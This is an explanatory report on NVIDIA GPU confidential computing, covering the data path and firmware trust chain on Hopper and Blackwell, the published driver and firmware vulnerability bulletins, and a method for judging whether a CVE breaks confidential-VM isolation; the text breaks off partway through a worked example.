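# GPU driver and firmware vulnerabilities and what they mean for confidential computing

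## What confidential mode protects and which code it trusts

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data secret while a computer processes it, even from the people who own and run the computer. Encryption already protects data on disks and networks, but data in use is harder to protect because a processor needs it in readable form and whoever controls the machine can usually inspect its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX partly solve this with confidential VMs, which are virtual machines whose memory the processor shields from the rest of the server.

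NVIDIA extended confidential computing to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for artificial intelligence, starting with its Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say the aim is to stop the host from reading or altering a customer's code and data, and to defeat simple taps on the wires between chips. The host here means the operator's machine, its administrators and its hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A GPU in confidential mode encrypts its traffic with the host and blocks host access to its memory.

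Software enforces much of this protection, and software has flaws. An operating system controls a GPU through a driver. The GPU also needs firmware, the low-level programs that run on the chip and on the controllers around it. Several times a year, vendors publish bulletins that disclose vulnerabilities in both drivers and firmware. The bulletins list each vulnerability's public identifier, called a CVE number, along with the versions it affects and the versions that fix it. A customer who cannot inspect the operator's machine can use attestation, in which the GPU signs a statement about its firmware and configuration and the customer checks it before sending anything secret.

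When a company rents an ordinary server to run a valuable model it has trained, an administrator employed by the provider can copy the model out of memory and read every question that users ask it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* separates three parties in this arrangement: the model owner, the owner of the data that goes into the model, and the service provider whose machines run it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets the goal that neither the hypervisor nor anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, including support staff, can read the model, its keys or the decrypted memory through normal platform controls. The operator is still trusted to keep the service available, launch the VM correctly and run the platform in the approved way.

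### One request, from the confidential VM to the GPU and back

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how data moves through an H100, a Hopper GPU, in confidential mode. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, the module that runs in the operating system's kernel, and intercepted the encryption calls made by CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source platform for running programs on GPUs. A user's question to a model takes roughly this route:

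1. The question arrives over an encrypted network connection that ends inside the confidential VM. The inference server, an ordinary application in that VM, decrypts it. The server's processor keeps the VM's memory encrypted under a key that the host lacks.
2. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. Software in the VM therefore encrypts the question again, with a key it shares with the GPU, and puts the result in a bounce buffer. This is a stretch of shared memory that the VM, the GPU and the host can all read.
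3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. It checks the data for tampering and decrypts it into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot reach.
4. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted data. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, came in earlier by the same route.
5. A copy engine encrypts the answer and writes it to the bounce buffer. Software in the VM verifies and decrypts it, and the inference server sends it to the user.

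Gu and colleagues could not look inside the CUDA driver, so they inferred how it moves user data by looking at which keys it requests. Their reconstruction is fairly reliable, because the slides of a 2023 conference talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, give the same sequence for the bounce buffer.

The keys come from a handshake between the kernel driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that manages the rest of the chip. The two agree on a master secret and derive all the other keys from it. On an H100, this produces 44 keys, 32 of them for the eight copy engines. AES-GCM encryption attaches an authentication tag to each message and varies the encryption with a counter that each end tracks separately. If the host changes a message or resends an old one, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails.

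In normal operation, the host can read the GPU directly through memory windows that PCIe devices expose, so encrypting the link alone would achieve little. Confidential mode closes most of these windows. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. The scan shows that the firewall broadly works, but NVIDIA has not published what those remaining fields contain.

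The host can still see some of the coordination between the driver and the GPU. The kernel driver's commands to the GSP are encrypted, but the message queue's headers and position pointers sit unencrypted in shared memory. An operator could use them to track when commands run, and could alter the pointers to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some commands. Transfer times also reveal something about transfer sizes. Gu and colleagues, who reported these findings to NVIDIA, did not recover any prompts or weights in their experiments.

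### The order in which GPU firmware starts

The host must turn on confidential mode before a confidential VM can use the GPU. The setting is stored in a memory chip on the GPU board and takes effect at the next reset. The reset starts a chain in which each stage checks the next.

An NVIDIA engineer described the sequence of this chain on the company's developer forum, and Gu and colleagues build on that description. The chain starts with a separate root-of-trust chip, on boards that have one, followed by the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) on the GPU, the GSP, and another security processor called SEC2. The separate chip and permanent code in the FSP both check the FSP's firmware.

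The GSP's firmware arrives differently. It ships inside the driver package, so the kernel driver in the confidential VM has to deliver it:

1. The driver places two programs, a small loader and the main GSP firmware, in shared memory and sends the FSP the loader's address, hashes and signature.
2. The FSP copies the loader onto the GPU, verifies NVIDIA's signature and allows it to run.
3. The loader copies the main firmware into GPU memory, verifies it in turn and starts it.

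Both checks happen after the files are copied into the GPU. The host can access the shared memory, but swapping a file there after the check doesn't change the copy already in the GPU.

SEC2's duties are less certain. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 creates the protected memory region and signs the attestation report, but according to the 2023 talk, the FSP does similar jobs. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security, since a customer has to trust both processors anyway. They also found code in the kernel driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, so the order above may not apply to newer chips.

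The VBIOS is firmware that the GPU loads from flash memory on its board, so it is in place before any driver runs. GPU firmware therefore has two update routes. The operator installs the VBIOS, and whoever builds the VM image chooses the driver and the GSP firmware that comes with it. In both cases, a valid signature proves that NVIDIA issued the file, but not that the file is recent, so an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature.

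### The components and who controls them

The table below applies to passthrough, in which a whole physical GPU belongs to one confidential VM. "Yes" in the last column means that an attacker who controls the component could access the customer's data or model, or could undermine the checks that protect them. "No, by design" means that NVIDIA's design is meant to limit such an attacker to obtaining encrypted data or interrupting service, though a flaw can let the attacker do more.

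| Component | Where it runs | Who updates it | Does confidentiality depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest application and CUDA libraries | Confidential VM, as ordinary programs | Builder of the VM image, usually the customer | Yes. They handle data in the clear. |
| Kernel driver | Kernel of the confidential VM | Builder of the VM image | Yes. It negotiates and hands out the encryption keys. |
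| Driver-loaded firmware | Mostly the GSP, on the GPU | Builder of the VM image, by choosing a driver version | Yes. It holds keys and manages the GPU. |
| VBIOS | GPU, from flash memory on its board | Operator | Yes. It takes part in starting the GPU. |
| Security processors (FSP, SEC2, separate root-of-trust chip) | GPU and its board | Nobody for the permanent boot code; operator for updatable board firmware | Yes. They verify other firmware and support attestation. |
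| CPU firmware and microcode | Server's main processor | Operator, with updates from AMD or Intel | Yes. They isolate the confidential VM. |
| NVSwitch firmware | Switch chips that connect the GPUs in a server | Operator | Yes in Protected PCIe, where GPU-GPU traffic is unencrypted. No, by design, where the GPUs encrypt it. Irrelevant to a single GPU. |
| BMC (baseboard management controller) | Its own processor on the server's motherboard | Operator | No, by design. |
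| HMC | Separate controller on NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX board | Operator | No, by design. |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Server's main processor, outside the confidential VM | Operator | No, by design. |
| vGPU manager | Host, on servers that divide a GPU among several VMs | Operator | No. Confidential mode does not support it. |

NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, written for confidential containers, rules out vGPU, and therefore the vGPU manager, as well as Multi-Instance GPU, which partitions one GPU in hardware. It also places the NVIDIA driver inside the VM and not on the host. A user on NVIDIA's forum, in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, pointed out that the first white paper showed several tenants sharing one confidential GPU and that the later one left this out.

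The "no" for management controllers warrants caution. A technician can use the BMC to control power, update firmware and open a virtual desktop on the server, all over a separate network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU shuts every management path to tenant data and leaves only basic health information on the rest, but this is the vendor's description of its own design. The register scan by Gu and colleagues covered the PCIe route and did not test the management paths.

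The third column of the table is awkward because NVIDIA assigns firmware rollout to the platform operator, the party that the customer does not want to trust with its data. A customer can rebuild a VM image with a corrected driver the day it appears, but has to wait for the operator to install a corrected VBIOS and needs attestation to find out whether the operator has done so.

### Attackers outside and inside the confidential VM

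An attacker outside the confidential VM may be the operator, an intruder in the operator's systems, or another tenant. Under passthrough, no two VMs use the same GPU at the same time, so another tenant would normally have to break into the host first, and would then have only the operator's powers. The next tenant to receive the GPU should find none of the previous tenant's data, because a reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the GPU becomes visible to the system again.

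Confidential mode is meant to stop this outside attacker, within limits. NVIDIA's white paper lists software attacks, rollback to older software, replayed data and basic physical attacks, such as recording PCIe traffic with a device, as threats the design addresses. It excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. NVIDIA's newer threat model also excludes side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use), and it excludes physical attacks without limiting these to sophisticated ones. Customers worried about physical attacks in the data centre should not assume that the white paper's broader claims still hold.

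Confidential mode does not protect the rest of the VM from an attacker already inside it, such as an unprivileged program, a user with a limited account, or an outsider who has taken over the inference server by sending it a malicious request. The guest operating system and the kernel driver have to do that, as on any other computer, and a flaw that gives an ordinary program administrator rights gives it access to everything in the VM. NVIDIA says that it does not protect against vulnerable inference code in the VM.

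The kernel driver runs inside the operator-proof boundary, but it reads queue pointers and completion signals from shared memory that the host can write to. If the driver mishandles a malformed value there, an outside attacker could conceivably gain a foothold inside. Whether a driver flaw threatens the boundary therefore depends on who can supply the input that triggers it.

### The confidential modes on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

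In single-GPU passthrough on Hopper, one confidential VM gets one GPU, and all traffic between them goes through the bounce buffer. Large models need more memory than one GPU has, so NVIDIA added a second mode, Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential VM all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitch chips of an air-cooled HGX server. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves traffic between GPUs over NVLink unencrypted. An attacker who can tap those links or compromise a switch might read or change that traffic. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, which helps against altered switch firmware but not against a physical tap.

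Protected PCIe also needs fairly recent software. Gu and colleagues give the minimum as VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01 and driver version 570. In its August release notes for driver 580, NVIDIA (2025) had already raised the VBIOS minimum to the 96.00.D9 series. NVIDIA also warns there that the mode cannot replace its encryption keys while running, so a customer who wants new keys has to shut down the VM and relaunch it.

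Blackwell's main change is encrypted NVLink. The GPUs have dedicated circuits for it, and according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* these run at close to the link's full speed. In August 2025, the white paper described eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM, but that month's release notes still allowed only one GPU per VM and called the limit temporary. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200 GPUs worked with driver 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption on both the HGX B200 and the HGX B300. In its B300 benchmark, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%.

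With a suitable processor, Blackwell is also meant to read the confidential VM's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link, which would eliminate the bounce buffer and its exposed queue data. But Gu and colleagues found that, as of driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still relied on the bounce buffer alone. Linux gained initial support for the encrypted link in version 6.19, in February 2026.

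The third generation, Rubin, moves the boundary from the server to the rack. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA has also packaged the older modes for Kubernetes, which runs applications in containers. The *Release Notes* for that package's first general release cover single H100 and H200 GPUs as well as Protected PCIe. Each group of containers runs in its own confidential VM, so the table applies with little change.

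The Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026) says that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 for developers of frontier models who run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The tenant controls the entire host and all its software. NVIDIA keeps the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary, but the tenant's host software and administrators are inside it. A flaw in the host operating system can therefore expose the model directly, whereas a confidential VM is built to withstand such a flaw.

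## Where the vulnerabilities are published and what the record contains

Most of what outsiders know about flaws in NVIDIA's GPU software comes from NVIDIA's own bulletins. No single bulletin covers a whole server, so anyone who wants the full list of published flaws for one machine has to combine several bulletins with CVE records and notices from the server's manufacturer.

### Where to look

The usual starting point is NVIDIA's product security page, which lists each bulletin's title, number, overall severity, CVE numbers, and dates of publication and last update. Readers can subscribe to email alerts for new bulletins and major revisions.

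On the same page, NVIDIA announced that from 1 October 2026 it would publish bulletins only on GitHub. It also said that both sites would run in parallel, which seems to contradict "only", so it is safer to check GitHub first. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026), a Japanese news report on a bulletin of 24 November, links to GitHub, while Security NEXT's September reports link to NVIDIA's support pages. The GitHub bulletins come in Markdown, which people can read easily, and in CSAF, a standard machine-readable format that an operator with thousands of servers can match against its inventory automatically.

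NVIDIA also assigns the CVE numbers for its own products and writes the CVE records. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds to the records whether it knows of any attacks, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds version ranges that scanning tools can use. GCVE (2026), a European database, puts all of this on one page. The records can appear later than the bulletin. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), a copy of NVIDIA's May 2026 driver bulletin, is dated 19 May, but NVIDIA published the matching CVE records on 26 May.

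After NVIDIA publishes a bulletin, server makers issue their own notices. A German government notice in GCVE links NVIDIA's driver bulletin of 8 October 2025 to notices from HP on 9 October, Dell on 10 October and Lenovo on 14 October. Such notices do not always cover servers. Dell's *DSA-2025-241* and *DSA-2026-015*, for example, both concern its client platforms (PCs). In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company with GPUs in Dell servers at a financial customer's closed site asked NVIDIA whether it had to install the May fix, after Dell's support staff had told it to ask NVIDIA.

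National agencies mostly pass on what NVIDIA has published. *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026), from Canada's Cyber Centre, lists little beyond products and versions. The UAE Cyber Security Council adds CVE numbers and scores for the high-severity flaws. These notices work well as alerts, but readers who need detail still have to open NVIDIA's bulletin.

### The bulletins that one HGX server needs

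NVIDIA splits its bulletins by product. The operator of an HGX server should watch at least the following:

- The GPU display driver bulletin, which also covers vGPU software and some firmware despite its name.
- Bulletins for the HMC on the HGX board. NVIDIA issued one for Hopper boards in March 2025, with two CVEs.
- Bulletins for the CUDA Toolkit, which developers use to build GPU programs.
- Bulletins for BlueField network cards, if the server has them. These cards have a BMC of their own, for which NVIDIA published a separate bulletin in January 2024.
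- Bulletins for Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, if the customer runs it.
- Bulletins for the software around the server, such as the switch operating system NVOS and Unified Fabric Manager, which manages networks. The latter appears in Cyber Centre's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026).

NVIDIA publishes separate bulletins for its DGX machines, which it sells as complete servers. Operators of other brands also have to follow the server maker's bulletins for the BMC on the motherboard, and AMD's or Intel's for the processor.

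Someone who reads only the driver bulletins can miss serious flaws. On 22 September 2026, eight days before the largest driver bulletin to date, NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in Infrastructure Controller, a program that manages fleets of bare-metal servers. According to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), the worst scored 9.8.

### One entry, field by field

CVE-2026-24187 had the highest score in the May 2026 driver bulletin. GCVE reproduces NVIDIA's full record, which breaks down as follows:

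| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Component | NVIDIA Display Driver for Linux | The flaw is somewhere in the Linux driver. |
| Flaw type | CWE-416, use after free | The driver keeps using memory that it has already released. An attacker may be able to put other data there first. |
| CVSS vector | AV:L, AC:L, PR:L and UI:N for the attack, S:C for its scope, and C:H, I:H and A:H for the damage | The score is 8.8, or "high". |
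| Impacts | Denial of service, escalation of privileges, information disclosure, data tampering, code execution | A successful attacker might be able to do almost anything. |
| Affected branches | R535, R580 and R595 | NVIDIA maintains several release lines in parallel, and these three have the flaw. |
| Fixed versions | 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05 | Earlier versions in the same branch are vulnerable. |

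The vector summarizes the attack in abbreviations. The attacker needs local access (AV:L) and an ordinary account (PR:L). The attack is not complex (AC:L) and requires no action by another user (UI:N). The three H's at the end stand for high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The remaining part, S:C, means that the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component to something protected separately. If the scope were unchanged, the score would be 7.8 instead of 8.8. NVIDIA does not specify what the attacker would reach, which could be the host or just another part of the same operating system. CVSS also has no metric value for an attacker who owns the hardware, so a customer cannot determine from the score whether the operator could use the flaw.

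To tell whether a driver has the fix, a reader has to find its branch and compare version numbers only within that branch. Driver 595.58.03, for example, has a higher number than 580.159.03 but lacks the fix.

### How little the entry contains about the mechanism

NVIDIA describes CVE-2026-24187 in two sentences. The first gives the component and flaw type, and the second lists the impacts. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026), the official record of a flaw in the vGPU manager, has an identical second sentence. Neither record identifies the function that contains the flaw or the request that triggers it.

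This gap is serious for confidential computing because a reader cannot tell whether the host could supply the triggering input. The entry for CVE-2026-24187 establishes only that the attacker has local access and a limited account. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* similarly reported that outsiders did not yet know in detail how the attacks in the October 2025 bulletin would work.

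Some entries are more specific. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026), which summarises all the flaws in the May bulletin, describes one flaw that appears when the compiler or processor reorders memory instructions and another in which a faulty number conversion leads to a buffer overflow. A skilled reader can also compare the open-source kernel driver's code before and after a fix. This is much harder with the GPU's firmware, because NVIDIA distributes it without source code.

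Neither Cybersecurity Help's summaries nor NVIDIA's records mention confidential mode. The CVE format allows separate scores for different scenarios, but NVIDIA gives CVE-2026-24187 and CVE-2026-24200 one score each, labelled "GENERAL". A customer therefore can't tell from NVIDIA's records whether the flaws affect confidential mode.

The data NVIDIA does provide can contain mistakes. In the record for CVE-2026-24200, the version numbers appear to be shifted by one row, so the R580 branch is listed with a version from R535, and R595 with one from R580. A scanner that relied on those fields could pass a vulnerable host. NVD introduced a different problem in the record for CVE-2026-24187 by adding Windows versions to a flaw that NVIDIA lists only for Linux.

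Older records can contain even less detail. For a vGPU flaw from 2025, GCVE (2025) lists only "R535, R570" as the affected versions and gives no fixed version. The database gave NVIDIA's records a quality score of 65 out of 100, based on 326 records from a 180-day period.

Third-party ratings can also mislead. Cybersecurity Help rates every flaw in the May bulletin as low, including one that NVIDIA scored at 8.8. It also attributes two of the flaws to a remote attacker but marks both as local in the vector. Anyone setting a minimum version should take the fixed version from NVIDIA's bulletin and use the databases only as a cross-check.

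### The driver bulletins since 2024

The table below gives the number of CVEs in NVIDIA's GPU driver bulletins. It omits bulletins from early 2024 and early 2025, and the figures before 2026 are minimums.

| Bulletin | CVEs | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | At least 8 | All eight rated high |
| 24 July 2025 | At least 7 | Only the flaws that affected Dell PCs |
| 8 October 2025 | At least 6 | Driver and vGPU software |
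| 28 January 2026 | 5 | Includes the Windows audio driver and the vGPU manager |
| 19 May 2026 | 15 | 13 in the driver, 2 in the vGPU manager |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 98 in the driver, 16 in vGPU software |

The first figure comes from TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms eight high-risk vulnerabilities in GeForce drivers, urges everyone updates*, and the second from Dell's notice. An unofficial search page for NVIDIA's bulletins, *Security Bulletin* (2025), lists six CVEs for October 2025. The same site's page for January, *Security Bulletin* (2026), lists only two of the five CVEs, so the October figure is probably too low.

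TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported 14 flaws in Nvidia's May 2026 bulletin, but Cybersecurity Help lists 15. TechRadar probably left out CVE-2025-33221, the only one with a 2025 number. It belongs in the count because it appears in both Vulners' copy of the bulletin and Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (May 2026)* (2026).

The year in a CVE number can differ from the year of disclosure because vendors reserve numbers in advance. NVIDIA reserved CVE-2026-24187 and CVE-2026-24200 within two seconds of each other in January, four months before it published either. Counting flaws by the year in their CVE numbers will therefore give the wrong totals for some bulletins.

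For September, Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) lists 63 of the 98 driver flaws as high severity and 35 as medium, and notes that some are in firmware. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) counts one critical, 76 high and 37 medium flaws in total. By subtraction, the 16 vGPU flaws include one critical, 13 high and two medium. The Hungarian report describes the update as being for older GPUs, but Security NEXT mentions no such limit, so owners of newer GPUs may need it too.

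The security press had reported no later GPU driver bulletin by the start of December 2026. The November bulletin on GitHub covers ten flaws in the software for Jetson and IGX, NVIDIA's computers for robots and industrial equipment.

### What the jump in September can and cannot show

September's bulletin contained more than seven times as many CVEs as May's. The interval between bulletins explains little of the increase, since it grew by only about a fifth, from 111 to 134 days.

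Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu gives a cause. Automated discovery is an obvious candidate, because programs that search code for flaws can quickly produce long lists. There is some evidence that such tools now contribute to NVIDIA's disclosures. On its acknowledgements page, NVIDIA credits the Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine, along with researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, for CVE-2025-33250, and thanks an AI agent from the security company Wiz. But these are two credits among hundreds, and neither concerns the September bulletin.

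Other vendors also released large batches that autumn. Security NEXT's November headlines include 655 patches from Oracle and nearly 800 vulnerabilities in Dell's network operating system. These batches would fit a general rise in automated vulnerability discovery, but such totals can include flaws in other companies' components, so they are weak evidence about NVIDIA's driver.

A single team can also cause a jump in the number of published flaws. NVIDIA credits Frédéric Perriot, of an Apple security team, with 26 consecutive CVE numbers from 2021. It credits its own Offensive Security Research team with 20 consecutive numbers from 2022 and another 14 from 2025. Of the 15 flaws in the May 2026 driver bulletin, seven have a named outside finder, and one researcher, JunDong Xie of Ant Group, found three of those. Without Xie's work, the bulletin might well have listed only 12 flaws.

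The number of published flaws also depends on reporting practice. NVIDIA decides whether a bug that its own staff find gets a CVE number, and whether several related bugs share one. A stricter disclosure policy would raise the count even if the code stayed the same. A rival chip with few published flaws may be safer, or fewer people may have examined it and its vendor may disclose less.

Many of the flaws in the September figures may have been in the driver for years, so the figures are not evidence that it became less secure over the summer. Fixing the flaws makes an updated machine safer, but anyone still running an older driver may be exposed to dozens of flaws that attackers now know to look for. HardverFokusz.hu lists 615.71.09 among the fixed Linux versions.

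Not all 114 flaws apply to a confidential VM. Confidential mode does not support the vGPU manager, which contains the bulletin's only critical flaw. Any flaws that exist only in the Windows driver also do not apply to a Linux guest.

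## How to decide whether a flaw breaks confidential isolation

NVIDIA's bulletins rate a flaw by the damage it could do on an ordinary computer. The customer of a confidential VM has the narrower concern of whether the operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems, could use the flaw to read or change protected data. Four questions usually settle this, or at least show which fact is missing. The first questions rely on facts that bulletins nearly always include, so many flaws can be ruled out early.

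### The questions, in order

1. Does the vulnerable code run in the confidential VM, on the GPU, on the host or in a management controller? The component name usually answers this. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), the record of a flaw from the May bulletin, places the fault in the driver's "kernel mode layer", which runs inside the confidential VM. A flaw in the vGPU manager is on the host.

2. Is that code active in the mode the customer uses? NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes name only Ubuntu 24.04 as the guest operating system, so a flaw in the Windows driver, such as the one in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24191*, does not affect a supported guest. The notes also exclude several features of CUDA, including direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. Such exclusions are weaker evidence. The code may still be in the driver, and an attacker inside the VM can try to call it whether or not NVIDIA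 supports it. It is safe to dismiss a flaw because the component isn't installed, but not just because NVIDIA doesn't support the feature.

3. Can an attacker outside the VM reach the code? The host can write to the shared memory that holds the bounce buffer and the driver's message queue. It can also tamper with firmware files before the GPU checks them. If the flawed code reads any of this, an outside attacker may be able to trigger the flaw. If the code handles only requests from programs in the VM, the attacker needs a foothold there first. The operator can always reach code on the host or in a management controller, so for those components the customer should ask whether the flaw gives the operator any power it lacked before.

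4. Would success reveal or alter protected data, or only stop the service? Protected data includes the encryption keys and the measurements used in attestation, since an attacker who can forge measurements can hide old firmware. A crash is a lesser matter, because the operator can switch the server off anyway. Sometimes a crash is even the safer outcome. In Protected PCIe, the GPU can run out of fresh counter values for its encryption, after which transfers fail and the application crashes. Reusing old values would put the data at risk.

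### The possible verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks isolation from outside | The operator or an intruder on the host can read or alter protected data. | A path from something the host controls to the flawed code, and an effect on data, keys or attestation. A vendor statement, a published exploit or the corrected source code can show this. |
| Weakens isolation from inside | A program or user in the VM can get at data that the guest system should deny it. | The code is active and handles requests from programs in the VM. Nothing suggests that the host can supply the input. |
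| Affects availability only | An attacker can crash or slow the service. | The vendor lists only denial of service, and the flaw type fits. |
| Does not apply | The customer's configuration lacks the vulnerable component. | The component and platform from the bulletin, compared with the release notes or an inventory. |
| Cannot be told | The answer depends on an unpublished fact. | A note of which fact is missing, so that someone can return to it. |

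The record for CVE-2026-24190 is short, but it has enough detail to judge where an attack would probably start. The driver fails to check a user's permission, which gives the user improper access to GPU resources. NVIDIA lists disclosure and tampering among the possible results. The code runs in the VM, and all three Linux branches in the record have the flaw. "User" suggests an account or program inside the VM, so the flaw weakens isolation from inside. The record doesn't strictly rule out an attack from the host, but corrupting a queue pointer would be an odd way for the host to trigger a missing permission check.

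Memory errors are harder to classify. The trigger for the use after free in CVE-2026-24187 could lie on either side of the boundary, so we can't tell from NVIDIA's record alone whether the flaw breaks confidential isolation.

A claim that a flaw "affects availability only" also deserves some suspicion when the flaw is a memory error. The vendor lists the impacts its engineers found, and attackers sometimes turn a crash into something worse. Security NEXT reported that the September bulletin included both NULL pointer dereferences and out-of-bounds writes. A NULL pointer dereference, in which a program follows an empty memory address, usually just causes a crash. An out-of-bounds write changes memory that the program should not touch, so a claim that it can only stop the service needs more support.

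### Why CVSS scores mislead here

The table below shows where the published CVSS vectors for four flaws from the May 2026 bulletin differ, along with each flaw's verdict for one GPU in passthrough. The vector for CVE-2026-24198 comes from Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) and uses the newer CVSS 4.0, while the one for CVE-2026-24201 comes from Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24201*. All four attacks need local access (AV:L) but no action by another user (UI:N), and none is scored as affecting anything beyond the vulnerable component.

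| Flaw | Component | Attack complexity | Privileges needed | Impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24190 | Kernel driver | Low (AC:L) | Ordinary account (PR:L) | All high (C:H, I:H, A:H) | 7.8 | Weakens isolation from inside |
| CVE-2026-24198 | Linux driver | Low (AC:L) | Administrator (PR:H) | Low, low, high (VC:L, VI:L, VA:H) | Rated low | Weakens isolation from inside, if only slightly |
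| CVE-2026-24200 | vGPU manager | High (AC:H) | Ordinary account (PR:L) | All high (C:H, I:H, A:H) | 7.0 | Does not apply |
| CVE-2026-24201 | vGPU manager | High (AC:H) | Ordinary account (PR:L) | Low, low, high (C:L, I:L, A:H) | 5.8 | Does not apply |

CVSS lowers the score when an attack requires more privileges. This makes sense on an ordinary server, where an administrator can read the data without exploiting anything. In confidential mode, the host's administrator is the attacker, so CVSS lowers the score for privileges the attacker already has.

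The size of the discount follows from the CVSS 3.1 formula. For CVE-2026-24190, the formula multiplies a constant by one number for each attack metric:

8.22 × 0.55 (AV:L) × 0.77 (AC:L) × 0.62 (PR:L) × 0.85 (UI:N) = 1.835

The CVSS formula then adds 5.873 for the three high impacts and rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 7.8. If the same attack needed administrator rights, PR:H would replace 0.62 with 0.27, lowering the product to 0.799 and the score to 6.7, which is "medium" instead of "high". An operator that fixes high-severity flaws first would fix this one later. CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in the HMC, requires administrator rights on the BMC, which the operator already has.

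Scoring a flaw as less severe because it requires high privileges (PR:H in CVSS) is fair when the flawed code runs inside the VM. CVE-2026-24198 is a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two operations, and only a privileged local user can exploit it. In confidential mode the Linux driver runs in the confidential VM, so that user is the customer's administrator, who can already read the VM's data. On the host, PR:H would describe the operator. How much PR:H reduces the risk therefore depends on which machine the attacker administers.

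The scores also cover components that confidential mode doesn't use. MITRE's record gives CVE-2026-24200, a flaw in the vGPU manager, a score of 7.0 with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. That may be right for a server that divides a GPU among tenants, but a confidential VM doesn't use the vGPU manager. Sorting the four flaws by score would put CVE-2026-24200 ahead of CVE-2026-24198, even though the customer runs the software affected by CVE-2026-24198 and not the vGPU manager.

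CISA's ratings don't show whether a flaw breaks confidential isolation. The agency rates whether it knows of attacks, whether attackers could automate them, and how much control they would gain. It gave CVE-2026-24190 the values "none", "no" and "total". CVE-2025-23284, a vGPU manager flaw from 2025, has the same three values in GCVE (2025), although it is on the other side of the isolation boundary.

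CVSS allows customers to adjust a score to their own environment. For a host-side flaw that scores 6.7 because it needs administrator rights, a customer can set the required privileges to "none", which raises the score to 8.4. For a flaw in a component that their environment doesn't include, the customer can set all three impacts to "none", which lowers the score to zero. The customer must answer the four questions before making either adjustment, so the adjusted score only records the conclusion. It is still useful to a company whose patching rules depend on CVSS scores.

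### CVE-2026-47574 and other flaws in the vGPU manager

The vGPU manager handles requests from tenants who may be hostile to one another, and several of its past flaws involve such requests. In CVE-2024-0146, a malicious guest could corrupt memory, according to GCVE. In CVE-2025-23284, a guest could overflow a buffer on the manager's stack, the memory area where a program keeps temporary data. NVIDIA lists code execution as a possible result of both.

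Other flaws are milder but also depend on VMs sharing a GPU. According to GCVE, CVE-2025-23290 could let a guest read GPU-wide statistics that other VMs' work might influence. CVE-2025-23285 let a guest reach global resources, and NVIDIA lists only denial of service as the result.

CVE-2026-47574, published on 30 September 2026, has the highest score in that month's bulletin. HardverFokusz.hu reports a score of 9.9 and says the flaw is in the Linux vGPU manager, but does not give the flaw type, the vector or the attacker's position.

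Under CVSS 3.1, which NVIDIA used for its May records, a score of 9.9 implies an attack over a network whose effects spread beyond the vGPU manager. An attack that needs local access cannot score above 9.3, one from a neighbouring network cannot score above 9.6, and one whose damage stays within the vulnerable component cannot score above 9.8. A tenant who logs in to one VM remotely and breaks out into the host would fit a score of 9.9, but so would other attacks.

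The four questions give a verdict without any of these details:

1. The vulnerable code runs on the host.
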